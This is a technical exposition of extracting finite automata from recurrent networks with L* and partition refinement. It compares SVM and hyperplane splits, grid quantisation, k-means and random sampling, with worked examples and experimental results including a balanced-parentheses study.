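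Weiss and colleagues begin with the whole space as one cell. The exploration takes (1, 0) off the waiting list. The network and S both accept, so there is no classification conflict, and the cell keeps S as its hypothesis state. Reading *a* leads to (−0.5, 0.87), which is in the same cell, but moves the hypothesis to T. This is a partition conflict between the empty word and *a*. Since S accepts and T rejects, the empty suffix separates them, so the check runs the network on the empty word and *a* themselves. The network accepts the empty word and rejects *a*, as the hypothesis does, so there is no counterexample and the cell must be split.

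Where the new boundaries run depends on the refinement procedure. A natural place for a cut is halfway between the two hidden states, which is 0.25 on the first coordinate and 0.43 on the second. What happens next depends on whether the check cuts only the first coordinate or both:

| Word | Hidden state | Network | Hypothesis state | Cell with one cut | Cell with both cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
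| empty word | (1, 0) | accept | S | right | lower right |
| a | (−0.5, 0.87) | reject | T | left | upper left |
| aa | (−0.5, −0.87) | reject | T | left | lower left |
| aaa | (1, 0) | accept | T | right | lower right |

Suppose the first coordinate is cut at 0.25. The exploration begins in the right cell, which is paired with S. Reading a leads to (−0.5, 0.87) in the left cell, which is paired with T. Reading another a leads to (−0.5, −0.87), also in the left cell, and the hypothesis stays in T, so there is no partition conflict. When (−0.5, −0.87) comes off the waiting list, the network and T both reject, so there is no classification conflict either. The left cell is already a state of the abstraction, so the exploration doesn't run the network any further. The waiting list is now empty, and the check accepts a hypothesis that is wrong about every non-empty word whose length is divisible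 by 3.

The cut perfectly separates the accepting hidden states from the rejecting ones, but it groups together two hidden states that behave differently. On the next a, one stays on the left and the other moves to the right. The hypothesis makes the same mistake by sending a and aa to the same state, so comparing it with the partition reveals no disagreement.

If the second coordinate is also cut at 0.43, (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87) are in different cells. The exploration starts in the lower right cell, paired with S, then moves to the upper left cell and on to the lower left cell, both paired with T. Two cells can be paired with the same state. Because the lower left cell is new, the exploration this time continues running the network from (−0.5, −0.87). The third a leads back to (1, 0) in the lower right cell, which is already paired with S, but the hypothesis remains in T.

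The conflict is between the empty word and aaa, and the empty suffix again separates S from T. The network and the hypothesis both accept the empty word. The network also accepts aaa, but the hypothesis rejects it, so the check returns aaa to L*.

Testing w₂s is essential here. The printed pseudocode would test only the path of the earlier visitor, the empty word, and find no error. It would then remove the new hidden state, (1, 0), from the cell's visitors, leaving none, and call the refinement procedure with no hidden states to separate (1, 0) from. In this example, two words lead to exactly the same hidden state, a coincidence that Weiss and colleagues consider improbable.

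L* adds aa and aaa to its main prefixes. The words a and aa have equal rows, but appending a to each gives aa, which the network rejects, and aaa, which it accepts. The table is therefore inconsistent, so L* adds the suffix a to distinguish a from aa. The new hypothesis has three states, one for each value of the word's length modulo 3, and accepts when that value is 0.

The next equivalence query starts with the partition from the previous one. The exploration matches the lower right, upper left and lower left cells with the counts 0, 1 and 2. The third a returns to the lower right cell and to the count 0, so the matching is complete and the check accepts. This time it is right, because the network has only three reachable hidden states, each in its own cell, so the abstraction represents it exactly.

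### Enumerating words instead

Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud drop the waiting list in a later variant, described in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*. They go through the words one by one, up to the length of the longest training sequence. For each, they run the network on the whole word and find the cell containing the hidden state it reaches. They compare that cell's class with the one the hypothesis gives the word, and use the network to settle any disagreement.

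In the rotation example with one cut, this variant would find the error that the parallel exploration misses. When it reaches aaa, the hidden state is back in the accepting cell on the right, but the hypothesis rejects aaa. The network accepts aaa, so the word is a counterexample. The variant can find it because it keeps following a word after the hidden state re-enters a known cell.

The drawback is the number of words. Wickramasinghe and colleagues train on binary words of up to 15 symbols, and there are 65,535 such words, including the empty one. A parallel exploration of ten cells over the same alphabet takes at most 20 steps of the network, regardless of the length of the words that lead to those cells.

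Wickramasinghe and colleagues also split a cell as soon as they find an accepting and a rejecting hidden state in it. Weiss and colleagues have no special rule for these mixed cells. Suppose their exploration visits two hidden states of different classes in one cell. If the paths to them lead to different hypothesis states, there is a partition conflict. If the paths lead to the same hypothesis state, the hypothesis must be wrong about one of them, and the check returns that path as a counterexample.

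### What a rejection and an acceptance guarantee

In the conference version, Weiss and colleagues give two guarantees: the check never returns a false counterexample, and it never refines the partition unnecessarily.

Every counterexample is real because the check returns a word only if the network and the hypothesis classify it differently. This holds even if the partition is poor or the hidden states don't form clusters, but a poor partition can delay or prevent the discovery of a counterexample.

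Weiss and colleagues conclude that concrete input to the network justifies every state of the extracted DFA. L* gives two prefixes different states only if the network's answers distinguish them, so a large and complicated DFA reflects the network's behaviour on actual words. If the partition is fixed in advance, badly placed cells can add complexity that doesn't come from the network and that minimisation doesn't remove.

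The check splits a cell only after finding two words that lead to it and a suffix that, when appended to both, makes the network accept one and reject the other. Anyone can verify this by running the network on the two extended words. This guarantees that the cell needed splitting, but the new boundary may still leave some hidden states on the wrong side.

Acceptance establishes only that the hypothesis is equivalent to the abstraction and that the network agrees with the hypothesis on every word the exploration followed. With m cells and s symbols, there are at most m × s + 1 such words. When the check wrongly accepted the first hypothesis for the rotating network, it had covered only the empty word, a and aa, and the next word in the sequence would have refuted the hypothesis.

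A more thorough search could test more words, but for some classes of network no procedure can always determine whether the automaton and the network are equivalent. The undecidability theorem of Marzouk and de la Higuera also implies that, for ReLU language models, no algorithm can compute in general how far an accepted probabilistic automaton is from the network. This holds for any choice of distance, because a distance of zero would mean that the two are equivalent.

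## Splitting a cell after a conflict

When a partition conflict yields no counterexample, the check passes two things to the refinement procedure: the newly arrived hidden state h, and the set H of hidden states that reached the same cell earlier. The procedure must turn the partition p into a new partition p′. Weiss and colleagues set two conditions:

1. For every hidden state h₁ in H, p′(h) ≠ p′(h₁). This removes the conflict, because h no longer shares a cell with any earlier visitor.
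2. For any two hidden states x and y, if p(x) ≠ p(y), then p′(x) ≠ p′(y). This stops a split from merging cells that earlier splits separated.

A new cell containing only h would meet both conditions but be useless, because networks rarely return to exactly the same vector. The next hidden state with the same role as h would land in the old cell and cause the same conflict. Weiss and colleagues therefore look for a boundary that leaves room around h for hidden states that behave like it, but keeps out neighbours that don't. They also want as few cells as possible, to keep the exploration short. The conflict gives no information about hidden states the exploration hasn't visited, so any boundary relies on a guess that nearby hidden states behave alike.

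In practice, Weiss and colleagues relax condition 1 and accept a split that separates h from at least one member of H. Any members left in the cell with h still lead to a different hypothesis state than h does, so they can trigger another split later. Condition 2 keeps the separated members apart. If each split separates at least one more member from h, the number of splits can't exceed the size of H. An imperfect split takes extra time but can't produce a false counterexample.

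### Support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel

Weiss and colleagues draw the boundary with a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two groups of points with the widest possible margin. Here one group contains only h, and the other is H. A Gaussian kernel measures how similar two hidden states are:

K(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²)

The value is 1 if x and y coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. After training, the SVM computes

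f(x) = αK(x, h) − Σ αᵢK(x, hᵢ) + b,

where the hᵢ are the members of H. Training sets b and the weights, which can't be negative, and the αᵢ add up to α. A hidden state goes to the same side as h if f(x) is positive, and to the other side if not.

Weiss and colleagues set γ to 1 divided by the number of coordinates. The exponent is then minus the average squared difference per coordinate, so two hidden states don't become less similar just because the network is larger. They also set C, the penalty for leaving a point on the wrong side or inside the margin, to 10⁴ to encourage perfect splits. C is also the largest value any weight can take.

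The kernel allows curved boundaries. Suppose there is only one coordinate, so that γ = 1, and h = 0 lies between two earlier hidden states at −1 and 1. The SVM puts boundaries at about −0.59 and 0.59, making the interval between them one cell and everything outside it the other. This one split separates h from both earlier states, which a cut at a single threshold could not do.

Weiss and colleagues write that the SVM always separates h from at least one member of H, but the cap on the weights allows exceptions. If the two visitors are at −0.05 and 0.05 instead, all three hidden states are so similar that a perfect split needs α to be about 107,000, more than ten times the cap. With α at 10,000, f is −1 at both visitors and about −0.81 at h, so all three are on the same side. The conflict remains, and training the same SVM again would give the same result.

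Weiss and colleagues used the default γ in scikit-learn, a Python machine learning library. Since version 0.22, that default has also divided by the variance of the data, which makes the kernel narrower when the hidden states are close together. The new default would perfectly split the example with visitors at −0.05 and 0.05, but the original code can produce different cells when run with a current version of the library. Setting gamma to "auto" restores the original value.

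Weiss and colleagues call the Gaussian kernel a natural choice and suggest that other kernels or classifiers may work as well, but they didn't test any.

### The tree of splits

Each SVM applies only to the cell it splits. Weiss and colleagues store the SVMs in a decision tree whose leaves are the cells. To find a hidden state's cell, they start at the root and follow the branch given by each SVM's output until they reach a leaf. A split replaces one leaf with an SVM and two new leaves, so it adds one cell. The first split of an extraction is an exception because it cuts several coordinates at once. The tree also guarantees condition 2. Two hidden states in different leaves stay separated because later splits never change the SVM that put them on different branches.

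The imaginary network for words without 000 shows how a tree grows. Suppose the partition has one cell and L* proposes the correct four-state DFA.

1. The conflict between the empty word and 0 comes first, as before, and the check separates 0.1 from 0.3 with a cut at 0.2.
2. The next 0 leads to 0.6, which shares the upper cell with 0.3. The suffix 0 separates the hypothesis states, and the new cut is at 0.45.
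3. Another 0 leads to 0.9, which shares the top cell with 0.6. The empty suffix separates the hypothesis states, and the new cut is at 0.75.

Three splits have produced four cells, each containing one hidden state, and the abstraction is now correct. Every split after the first divided the top cell, so the tree is a chain. Finding the cell that contains 0.1 takes one comparison, and finding the one that contains 0.9 takes three.

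The time to look up a cell can grow linearly with the number of cells. With 100 cells, a chain-shaped tree can require 99 comparisons, whereas a balanced tree needs at most seven. The number of stored SVMs also grows linearly. Omlin and Giles's grid avoids both the longer lookups and the stored SVMs, because a simple calculation on the coordinates gives the cell. Weiss and colleagues don't consider this growth a problem, since their partitions gain only one cell per split.

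### Cutting halfway between two hidden states

Wickramasinghe and colleagues, who presented their variant at a conference in October 2025, regarded training SVMs as potentially expensive and replaced them with a formula. To separate two hidden states h₁ and h₂, they compute

- z = h₂ − h₁,
- m = (h₁ + h₂)/2,
- b = −z · m.

The boundary is the hyperplane z · x + b = 0, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. It passes through the midpoint m at right angles to the line from h₁ to h₂. Hidden states with z · x + b > 0 go to the cell of h₂, and the rest go to the cell of h₁.

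For example, let h₁ = (0.2, 0.1) and h₂ = (0.8, 0.5). Then z = (0.6, 0.4), m = (0.5, 0.3) and b = −0.42, so the boundary is the line 0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂ = 0.42. The formula gives −0.26 for h₁ and 0.26 for h₂. A third hidden state at (0.6, 0.1) gives −0.02, so it falls just on h₁'s side of the boundary.

The rule amounts to putting each hidden state with whichever of h₁ and h₂ is nearer, because

z · x + b = ½(‖x − h₁‖² − ‖x − h₂‖²).

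The calculation needs no training, and looking up a cell takes one dot product at each node of the tree. *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from RNNs via iterative partitioning and spectral learning*, a later proposal by Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud, also suggests hyperplanes as one way to split cells when extracting automata that give words numerical weights. They haven't yet implemented the proposal.

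Wickramasinghe and colleagues use the same formula when they find an accepting and a rejecting hidden state in one cell. They apply it to the hidden state that conflicts with the cell's class and the mean of the cell's other hidden states. The resulting cut may leave some of those other states on the same side as the conflicting one. For example, if the other states lie at 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, their mean is 0.3. A conflicting state at 0.9 then produces a cut at 0.6, which leaves 0.7 on the same side as 0.9.

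Even so, a cut based on the mean always separates the conflicting hidden state from at least one of the others, as long as the conflicting state doesn't equal their mean. If all the others were on its side of the hyperplane, their mean would be there too, but the hyperplane puts the mean on the opposite side. The relaxed condition 1 therefore holds without any training. The exception occurs, for example, when h = 0 and the other states are −1 and 1, because their mean is also 0, so z = 0 and there is no hyperplane.

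Wickramasinghe and colleagues' text and pseudocode differ on which hidden states to separate after a conflict between two words w₁ and w₂. In the text, they are the states after w₁ and w₂, while in the pseudocode they are the states after w₁s and w₂s, where s is the separating suffix. For the network that rejects words containing 000, the conflict between the empty word and 0 has the suffix 00. The cut would fall at 0.2, between 0.1 and 0.3, according to the text, but at 0.75, between 0.6 and 0.9, according to the pseudocode. The cut at 0.75 divides accepting from rejecting hidden states but leaves 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in one cell.

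Such a cell would be too coarse for the parallel exploration, but Wickramasinghe and colleagues use a word's final cell only to look up a class. Their cells need to separate accepting from rejecting hidden states but don't need to predict where the next symbol leads.

### When both methods draw the same boundary

If H has only one member h₁, the Gaussian-kernel SVM and the hyperplane formula give the same split. The weights of the two groups must have equal sums, so the SVM's function becomes

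f(x) = α(K(x, h) − K(x, h₁)) + b.

For the widest margin, f must be 1 at h and −1 at h₁. With k = K(h, h₁), this gives α(1 − k) + b = 1 and −α(1 − k) + b = −1. Adding the two equations gives b = 0, so the boundary is the set of points where K(x, h) = K(x, h₁). Since the kernel depends only on distance and decreases as distance grows, these are exactly the points equally far from h and h₁, which form the perpendicular bisector of the segment between them.

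This holds for every value of γ. If h and h₁ are so close that α reaches its cap, several values of b are optimal, but they lie symmetrically around 0, and choosing the middle one gives the same hyperplane. The cuts in the network for words without 000 therefore fell halfway between hidden states, because each conflict there involved only one earlier hidden state.

The methods can differ only when H has two or more members. The SVM's boundary then depends on all of them and can curve around h, while the hyperplane depends only on h and one member of H. For h = 0 and H = {−1, 1}, cutting halfway between h and one member leaves the other in the same cell as h, so separating h from all of H takes two cuts. The SVM needs only one split, but it has to be trained and is slower to evaluate. Which method is better overall depends on how often H has several members and how they are arranged.

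### An experiment with 27 languages

Wickramasinghe and colleagues compared the two kinds of split on 27 regular languages. Seven were the Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages over {0, 1}, and the other 20 were simple languages over two or three letters, such as the set of words that contain 101. For each language, they trained one LSTM and one GRU, each with a single layer of 16 hidden units. They extracted a DFA from each network using hyperplane splits, then repeated the extraction using SVM splits with everything else unchanged. Each extraction had a 10-second limit.

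With hyperplane splits, the extracted DFA fully matched the network for 25 of the 27 LSTMs and 23 of the 27 GRUs, by the paper's own count. Agreement for the other four GRUs was between 90% and 99%. For the other two LSTMs, the extraction was still making changes when time ran out.

Some of the matched networks had learned the wrong language. The LSTM and the GRU trained to recognize words with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s each classified only 83% of words correctly, and the extracted DFAs reproduced their mistakes. An extraction method should reproduce such mistakes, since its target is the language the network actually learned.

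However, these accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well the hyperplanes work. This variant runs the network on every word anyway, so comparing the network's answer directly with the hypothesis, without any partition, would find a counterexample at least as early. The test words were also all the words up to the maximum training length, the same range the teacher searches, so a full match shows agreement only on words of up to 15 symbols, or 10 for three-letter alphabets.

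Wickramasinghe and colleagues compared the running times with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which considers the size and direction of the differences within pairs. They tested both the total time and the time at which each extraction made its last change, meaning its last split or counterexample. Their published times break down as follows:

| | LSTMs | GRUs |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods ran for the full 10 seconds | 18 | 20 |
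| Hyperplanes finished first | 9 | 7 |
| SVMs finished first | 0 | 0 |
| p-value for total time | 0.004 | 0.046 |
| Hyperplanes made their last change first | 23 | 20 |
| SVMs made their last change first | 4 | 7 |
| p-value for last change | 0.004 | 0.042 |

Most pairs tie on total time because both runs hit the limit, and the usual form of the test ignores ties. That leaves nine LSTM pairs. Hyperplanes were faster in all nine, which gives a two-sided p-value of 2/2⁹, or about 0.004, the smallest possible with nine pairs. This is good evidence that hyperplanes are faster when an extraction can finish within 10 seconds, but it provides no information about the other 18 LSTMs. Wickramasinghe and colleagues warn that total time is not always a reliable measure, because so many runs ended at the limit.

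Even where the total times differ, the time spent making the splits explains little of the gap. For the LSTM trained on words that start with 1, the last change came after 0.15 seconds with hyperplanes and after 0.19 seconds with SVMs. The hyperplane run finished at 0.63 seconds, while the SVM run continued to the time limit. Nearly all the extra time went into checking further words after the last split, probably because looking up cells is slower with SVMs.

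Comparing the times of the last change avoids most of the ties, and by this measure the advantage of hyperplanes depends on how hard the network is. On 33 of the 54 networks, both methods made their last change within four seconds, and hyperplanes were faster on every one. On the other 21, SVMs were faster on 11 and hyperplanes on 10. The measure is imperfect because a method that finds a useful counterexample late can appear slow. But these times are no evidence that hyperplanes are faster on the harder networks, where saving time would matter most.

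The small scale also limits the comparison. No hyperplane extraction ended with more than 17 cells, so each involved few splits. Either method could do better on larger partitions. An SVM takes longer to train when H has more members, but its curved boundary can also avoid several cuts when H is large. Bigger networks also take longer to run, so the choice of boundary accounts for a smaller share of the total time. Weiss and colleagues used hidden sizes of up to 500, and the experiment doesn't show whether hyperplanes would speed up extraction from networks that large.

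The experiment also didn't test the complete method of Weiss and colleagues, because the SVM runs used the new variant's word-by-word search instead of the parallel exploration. It compared two boundaries within one algorithm, so the times can't show which of the two algorithms is faster.

### Starting from k-means clusters

Wickramasinghe and colleagues also tried to reduce the number of splits by starting with several cells. They grouped each LSTM's hidden states with k-means and used the clusters as the first partition. They used the elbow method to choose k, the number of clusters beyond which adding another doesn't make the clusters much tighter, and got between two and five starting cells.

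The extracted DFAs were about as accurate as before, and the extractions needed fewer splits but weren't faster (p = 0.97). Wickramasinghe and colleagues conclude that the time spent on clustering cancelled out the time saved by splitting less.

The published times favour k-means less than that conclusion suggests. On 17 of the 27 LSTMs, both versions ran for the full 10 seconds. On nine of the other ten, starting from clusters was slower, usually by 0.4 to 1.6 seconds. The exception was the language of words without 000, where the time fell from 10 seconds to 2.88. The p-value of 0.97 fits a one-sided test of whether k-means makes extraction faster, in which a value near 1 points towards k-means making it slower. A two-sided test on the same times gives about 0.06, which is weak evidence that the k-means start slows extraction.

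## Accuracy and counterexamples compared with fixed partitions and random sampling

To test the whole procedure, Weiss and colleagues trained 180 networks on randomly generated regular languages. They drew 30 minimal DFAs: ten with 5 states and 3 symbols, ten with 5 states and 5 symbols, and ten with 10 states and 3 symbols. For each DFA they trained three two-layer GRUs and three two-layer LSTMs, with hidden sizes of 50, 100 and 500.

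Weiss and colleagues trained each network on 5,000 words of 1 to 100 symbols. They generated the words by favouring transitions that keep all currently reachable states within reach, because in many DFAs a uniformly random word soon enters a rejecting state that it can never leave. They also trained the networks to classify every prefix of a word as well as the word itself.

The networks in these experiments are small by current standards. The largest has at most about three million weights, whereas current language models have billions and are mostly transformers, which aren't recurrent. Follow-up work hasn't used larger networks either, since Wickramasinghe and colleagues used a single layer of 16 units. The experiments are still useful for comparing extraction methods, because every method was tested on the same networks.

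### Results on 180 networks

Each extraction had a 30-second limit, after which the latest hypothesis counted as the result. The first refinement split the hidden-state space along ten coordinates, giving up to 1,024 cells. Before accepting a hypothesis, the teacher also tested it on 100 random words of up to 10 symbols. Each row below gives averages over ten LSTMs and ten GRUs.

| States, symbols | Hidden size | LSTM: states found | LSTM: counterexamples | LSTM: seconds | GRU: states found | GRU: counterexamples | GRU: seconds |
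|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3 | 50 | 10.8 | 2.5 | 6.8 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| 5, 3 | 100 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 5, 3 | 500 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 6.3 |
| 5, 5 | 50 | 19.9 | 3.0 | 16.7 | 11.8 | 2.8 | 16.0 |
| 5, 5 | 100 | 6.6 | 2.4 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 7.2 |
| 5, 5 | 500 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 18.3 | 4.9 | 2.1 | 12.3 |
| 10, 3 | 50 | 67.8 | 5.2 | 31.0 | 76.2 | 5.6 | 29.1 |
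| 10, 3 | 100 | 23.4 | 4.6 | 21.2 | 23.3 | 4.7 | 13.9 |
| 10, 3 | 500 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 16.3 | 10.0 | 3.8 | 12.0 |

Weiss and colleagues compared each DFA with its network on the training words and on 1,000 random words of each of the lengths 10, 50, 100 and 1,000. They report results for 18 groups of ten networks. In 14 groups, the networks' average test accuracy and the DFAs' agreement with the networks at every length both round to 100%. In two LSTM groups with 99% test accuracy, agreement was 99% or better. The remaining two groups are the 50-unit networks trained on ten-state languages, which had lower test accuracy (91% for the LSTMs, 94% for the GRUs). The DFAs agreed with the LSTMs on 88–92% of the random words and with the GRUs on 92–97%.

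Long random words can be an easy test because a DFA that gets the inescapable rejecting state right will classify most of them correctly, which also makes them poor training material. The training words are harder to classify correctly by chance, and agreement on them was within about a percentage point of agreement on words of 1,000 symbols. The longest counterexample in the experiment had 20 symbols, so short words were enough to correct DFAs that also performed well on very long words.

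The 100-unit GRUs trained on ten-state languages have a test accuracy of 100%, yet their DFAs average 23.3 states. L* creates a state only when the network's answers require it, so a network that followed its ten-state language exactly could never produce more than ten. At least some of these GRUs must deviate from their language, but too rarely to affect the second decimal place of the accuracy. By contrast, at least one DFA from the 500-unit GRUs on five-symbol languages is too small, since those DFAs average 4.9 states.

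Running time depended more on how well a network had learned its language than on the network's size. On ten-state languages, extraction took an average of 31 seconds from LSTMs with 50 units and 16 seconds from those with 500. Each step of a larger network takes more computation, but the automata extracted from the larger networks were simpler.

Agreement with the network is a weaker result than recovery of the exact language. In the conference version, Weiss and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with 54 networks. For 36 of them, the extraction ended by accepting a DFA for exactly the language the network had been trained on.

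### Quantisation with two intervals per coordinate

Weiss and colleagues then applied Omlin and Giles's quantisation to the same 180 networks. They used the coarsest possible grid, which splits each coordinate into two intervals, and placed the split at zero because an LSTM's memory vector has no fixed range. Even this grid has at least 2⁵⁰ cells, about 10¹⁵, for the smallest networks. They allowed 500 seconds per network.

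That was often too little time to explore all the reachable cells, so many of the DFAs lacked transitions and couldn't classify every word. Weiss and colleagues therefore reported coverage, the share of words that a DFA can follow to the end, and measured accuracy only on those words. The next table gives coverage for words of 100 symbols, along with the accuracy of refinement and of k-means on words of that length.

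| States, symbols | Hidden size | LSTM: refinement | LSTM: k-means | LSTM: grid coverage | GRU: refinement | GRU: k-means | GRU: grid coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3 | 50 | 100% | 85% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5, 3 | 100 | 100% | 81% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5, 3 | 500 | 100% | 86% | 42% | 100% | 100% | 13% |
| 5, 5 | 50 | 99% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5, 5 | 100 | 100% | 83% | 91% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
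| 5, 5 | 500 | 100% | 98% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 10, 3 | 50 | 88% | 65% | 44% | 92% | 84% | 27% |
| 10, 3 | 100 | 99% | 75% | 32% | 100% | 94% | 34% |
| 10, 3 | 500 | 100% | 89% | 0% | 100% | 99% | 0% |

Quantisation worked on the easiest networks. In six of the 18 groups it covered words of every length tested, with an accuracy of 99% or 100%, though it took roughly 15 to 75 times as long as refinement. Its DFAs averaged about 17,000 to 103,000 states. These seem to be sizes before minimisation, which requires a complete DFA. If so, the comparison with refinement's five or ten states is harsher than necessary on the finished DFAs, which could have been minimised first, but not on the unfinished ones.

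On the words it covered, quantisation was nearly always at least 94% accurate and often perfect. Weiss and colleagues suggest that the grid may be fine enough to capture how the network works, or so fine that almost every hidden state explored got its own cell. In the second case, the DFA is little more than a record of the network's outputs, and its accuracy is high because it was measured only on words the search had already tried.

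For the largest networks, the cell counts support the second reading. Over three symbols there are 88,573 words of up to 10 symbols. On the 500-unit networks trained on ten-state languages, the search ended with about 65,000 cells for the LSTMs and 82,000 for the GRUs. It covered all the test words of length 10 and none of length 50, much as a list of short words would. Over five symbols, 40,000 to 50,000 cells are enough to list all words up to length 6 and some of length 7, and coverage at length 10 was 2–3%. In the six groups with full coverage, however, different words must have shared cells, since no list of short words can classify a word of 1,000 symbols.

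### Clustering with k-means

For the k-means comparison, which had no time limit, Weiss and colleagues recorded the hidden states that each network reached after 5,000 different prefixes of training words. They clustered these with k = 1, 6, 11 and so on up to 31, built a DFA from each clustering, and kept the one that agreed best with the network on the test set.

On GRUs trained on five-state languages, k-means did as well as refinement, with 99–100% agreement at every length. It took 22 to 92 seconds, mostly for clustering, while refinement took 3 to 16. On GRUs trained on ten-state languages, k-means did worse than refinement at the smaller hidden sizes.

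The method did clearly worse on LSTMs. For five-state languages, the extracted automata agreed with the networks on between 80% and 86% of words of 100 symbols in five of the six groups, although the networks were 99–100% accurate. For ten-state languages, agreement dropped as low as 65%. These scores are worse than they sound, because even hypotheses of about two states, which Weiss and colleagues obtained by switching off the method's safeguards, agreed with most groups of networks on 55–75% of words.

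Weiss and colleagues call the difference between LSTMs and GRUs curious and don't explain it. One possible cause is that the coordinates of an LSTM's memory vector can grow large, while those of a GRU's hidden state stay between −1 and 1. Because k-means groups points by distance, it would then group the LSTM's states mainly by their largest coordinates. Nobody has tested this on these networks, and it wouldn't explain why 500-unit LSTMs on five-symbol languages reached 98%.

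The range of k also limited the method in some cases. For the 100-unit GRUs on ten-state languages, the average k of the best DFA was 31.0. Since 31 was the largest value tried, it must have been the best for all ten networks, and a larger k might have done better still. The gap between 94% and 100% in that group is therefore partly due to where the search stopped. This explanation is weaker for the LSTMs on five-state languages, where the best k averaged between 18 and 26.

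### Where random words are enough

Neither comparison shows that L* needs a partition. A teacher could instead test each hypothesis on random words and accept it if they reveal no error. Mayr and Yovine proposed this in 2018 and analyzed how reliable the result is. If the hypothesis is wrong about a fraction ε of the words that the sampler draws, m independent samples all miss the error with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. With 1,000 samples, the teacher accepts a hypothesis that is wrong about 1% of words with probability 0.00004, and one that is wrong about 0.1% with probability 0.37.

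Random sampling was enough to extract correct DFAs for the Tomita grammars. Weiss and colleagues trained a one-layer GRU with 50 units on each of the seven languages. Six of the networks learned their language within ten passes through the data. The exception was the network for the sixth grammar (words in which the numbers of 0s and 1s differ by a multiple of 3), which took repeated attempts, the first reaching only 78% validation accuracy. Refinement extracted the correct DFA from each trained network in under a second. L* with random sampling alone, using up to 1,000 words per query, also found all seven, but took about 10 seconds each because it has to work through its samples before it can accept a hypothesis.

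Sampling also succeeded on many of the random languages with 5 or 10 states. For three of the Tomita grammars, the first counterexample in the refinement runs came from the 100 random words that the teacher tries before accepting. The high accuracies on the 180 networks are therefore evidence for the combination of partition and random words, but they don't show how much the partition contributed.

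### Balanced parentheses

Weiss and colleagues wanted a language for which random words would fail to find counterexamples, so they chose balanced parentheses over a 28-symbol alphabet of the letters a to z and the two parentheses. Letters can appear anywhere, so a(a)ba belongs to the language. The language isn't regular, because a DFA can't count open parentheses without limit, but for every n some DFA handles nesting up to depth n. The nesting depth that an extracted DFA handles is therefore a natural measure of progress.

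The comparison with random sampling used one GRU and one LSTM, each with two layers of 50 units and trained on about 44,700 words. The longest words had 73 symbols for the GRU and 81 for the LSTM, and nesting went up to 11 levels deep. Both networks classified all their training words correctly. L* then ran twice on each network, for up to 400 seconds each time, once with refinement and once with a sampler. The sampler tried up to 1,000 uniformly random words of each length, starting at length 1, until it found a counterexample.

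| | GRU: refinement | GRU: sampling | LSTM: refinement | LSTM: sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest nesting depth | 8 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Agreement on training words | 99.98% | 87.12% | 99.98% | 94.19% |

With refinement, the counterexamples came in an orderly sequence:

| Counterexample | GRU: seconds | LSTM: seconds |
|---|---|---|
| )) | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| (()) | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| ((())) | 2.1 | 3.1 |
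| 4 nested pairs | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 5 nested pairs | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 nested pairs | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| 7 nested pairs | 6.6 | 6.3 |
| 8 nested pairs | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 9 nested pairs | – | 14.0 |
| an unbalanced word containing a v | 10.7 | – |
| a word containing an a and a z | 8.3 | – |

The sampler also found )) quickly. For the GRU, it then took 32.6 seconds to find (()i)ma and found no more counterexamples. For the LSTM, it then took 57.5 seconds to find tg(gu()uh) and another 231.5 seconds to find ((wviw(iac)r)mrsnqqb)iew.

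The first counterexample is )) because L* initially gives ( and ) the same state. Both are rejected as one-symbol words, and nothing in the table distinguishes them yet. The hypothesis correctly accepts (), so it also accepts )). After L* corrects this, each hypothesis accepts balanced words up to some depth and sends anything deeper to a permanent rejecting state.

Weiss and colleagues don't list the conflicts behind the later counterexamples, but the parallel exploration produces exactly this sequence if the network keeps a separate region of hidden states for each depth. Take the hypothesis that handles depth 1:

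1. Reading ( leads to a cell whose hypothesis state means "one parenthesis open".
2. Reading another ( takes the network to a hidden state for two open parentheses, while the hypothesis moves to its rejecting state. If this hidden state has a cell of its own, the exploration continues from there.
3. Reading ) takes the network back to the region for one open parenthesis, and so to the cell from step 1. The hypothesis is still in its rejecting state, so there is a partition conflict between the words ( and (().
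4. The suffix ) separates the two hypothesis states. The hypothesis accepts and rejects (()), but the network accepts both, so (()) goes back to L*.

If the hidden states for one and two open parentheses share a cell instead, the conflict comes a step earlier, between ( and ((. The suffix is again ), but the network and the hypothesis both accept () and reject ((), so the check splits the cell and continues. For a hypothesis that handles nesting up to depth n, the same steps lead to a counterexample with n + 1 nested pairs.

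The letters hardly slow this search down. Reading a letter should leave the network in roughly the same hidden state, and if the new state is in the same cell, the search does not continue from it. Each letter then adds only one network step per cell. This is also why the counterexamples contain no letters until the end.

A uniform sampler chooses every symbol at random, so it rarely produces balanced words with deep nesting. A random seven-symbol word has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being balanced and nested at least two deep, so 1,000 samples of that length will usually include no such word. At 24 symbols, the length of the last counterexample the sampler found, the chance of a balanced word nested at least three deep is about 1 in 13,000.

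This handicap depends partly on the decision to start with short words. Longer words contain more parentheses, and at 100 symbols about 1 random word in 120 is balanced and at least three deep. A sampler that started at that length would have found depth 3 in seconds. But its counterexample would have added 100 prefixes to L*'s table and been longer than any word in the networks' training data. The sampler would also soon have stalled again, because only about one word in a billion at that length is nine deep. The experiment shows convincingly that uniform sampling can't reach deep nesting, but the exact depths of 2 and 3 largely reflect this particular sampler and its time limit.

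Sampling doesn't have to be uniform. In *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues also treat the network as a black box, but they use the hypothesis to guide the choice of test words. On the parentheses networks, Weiss and colleagues compared refinement only with uniform sampling, so the results don't show how refinement would compare with a sampler guided by the hypothesis.

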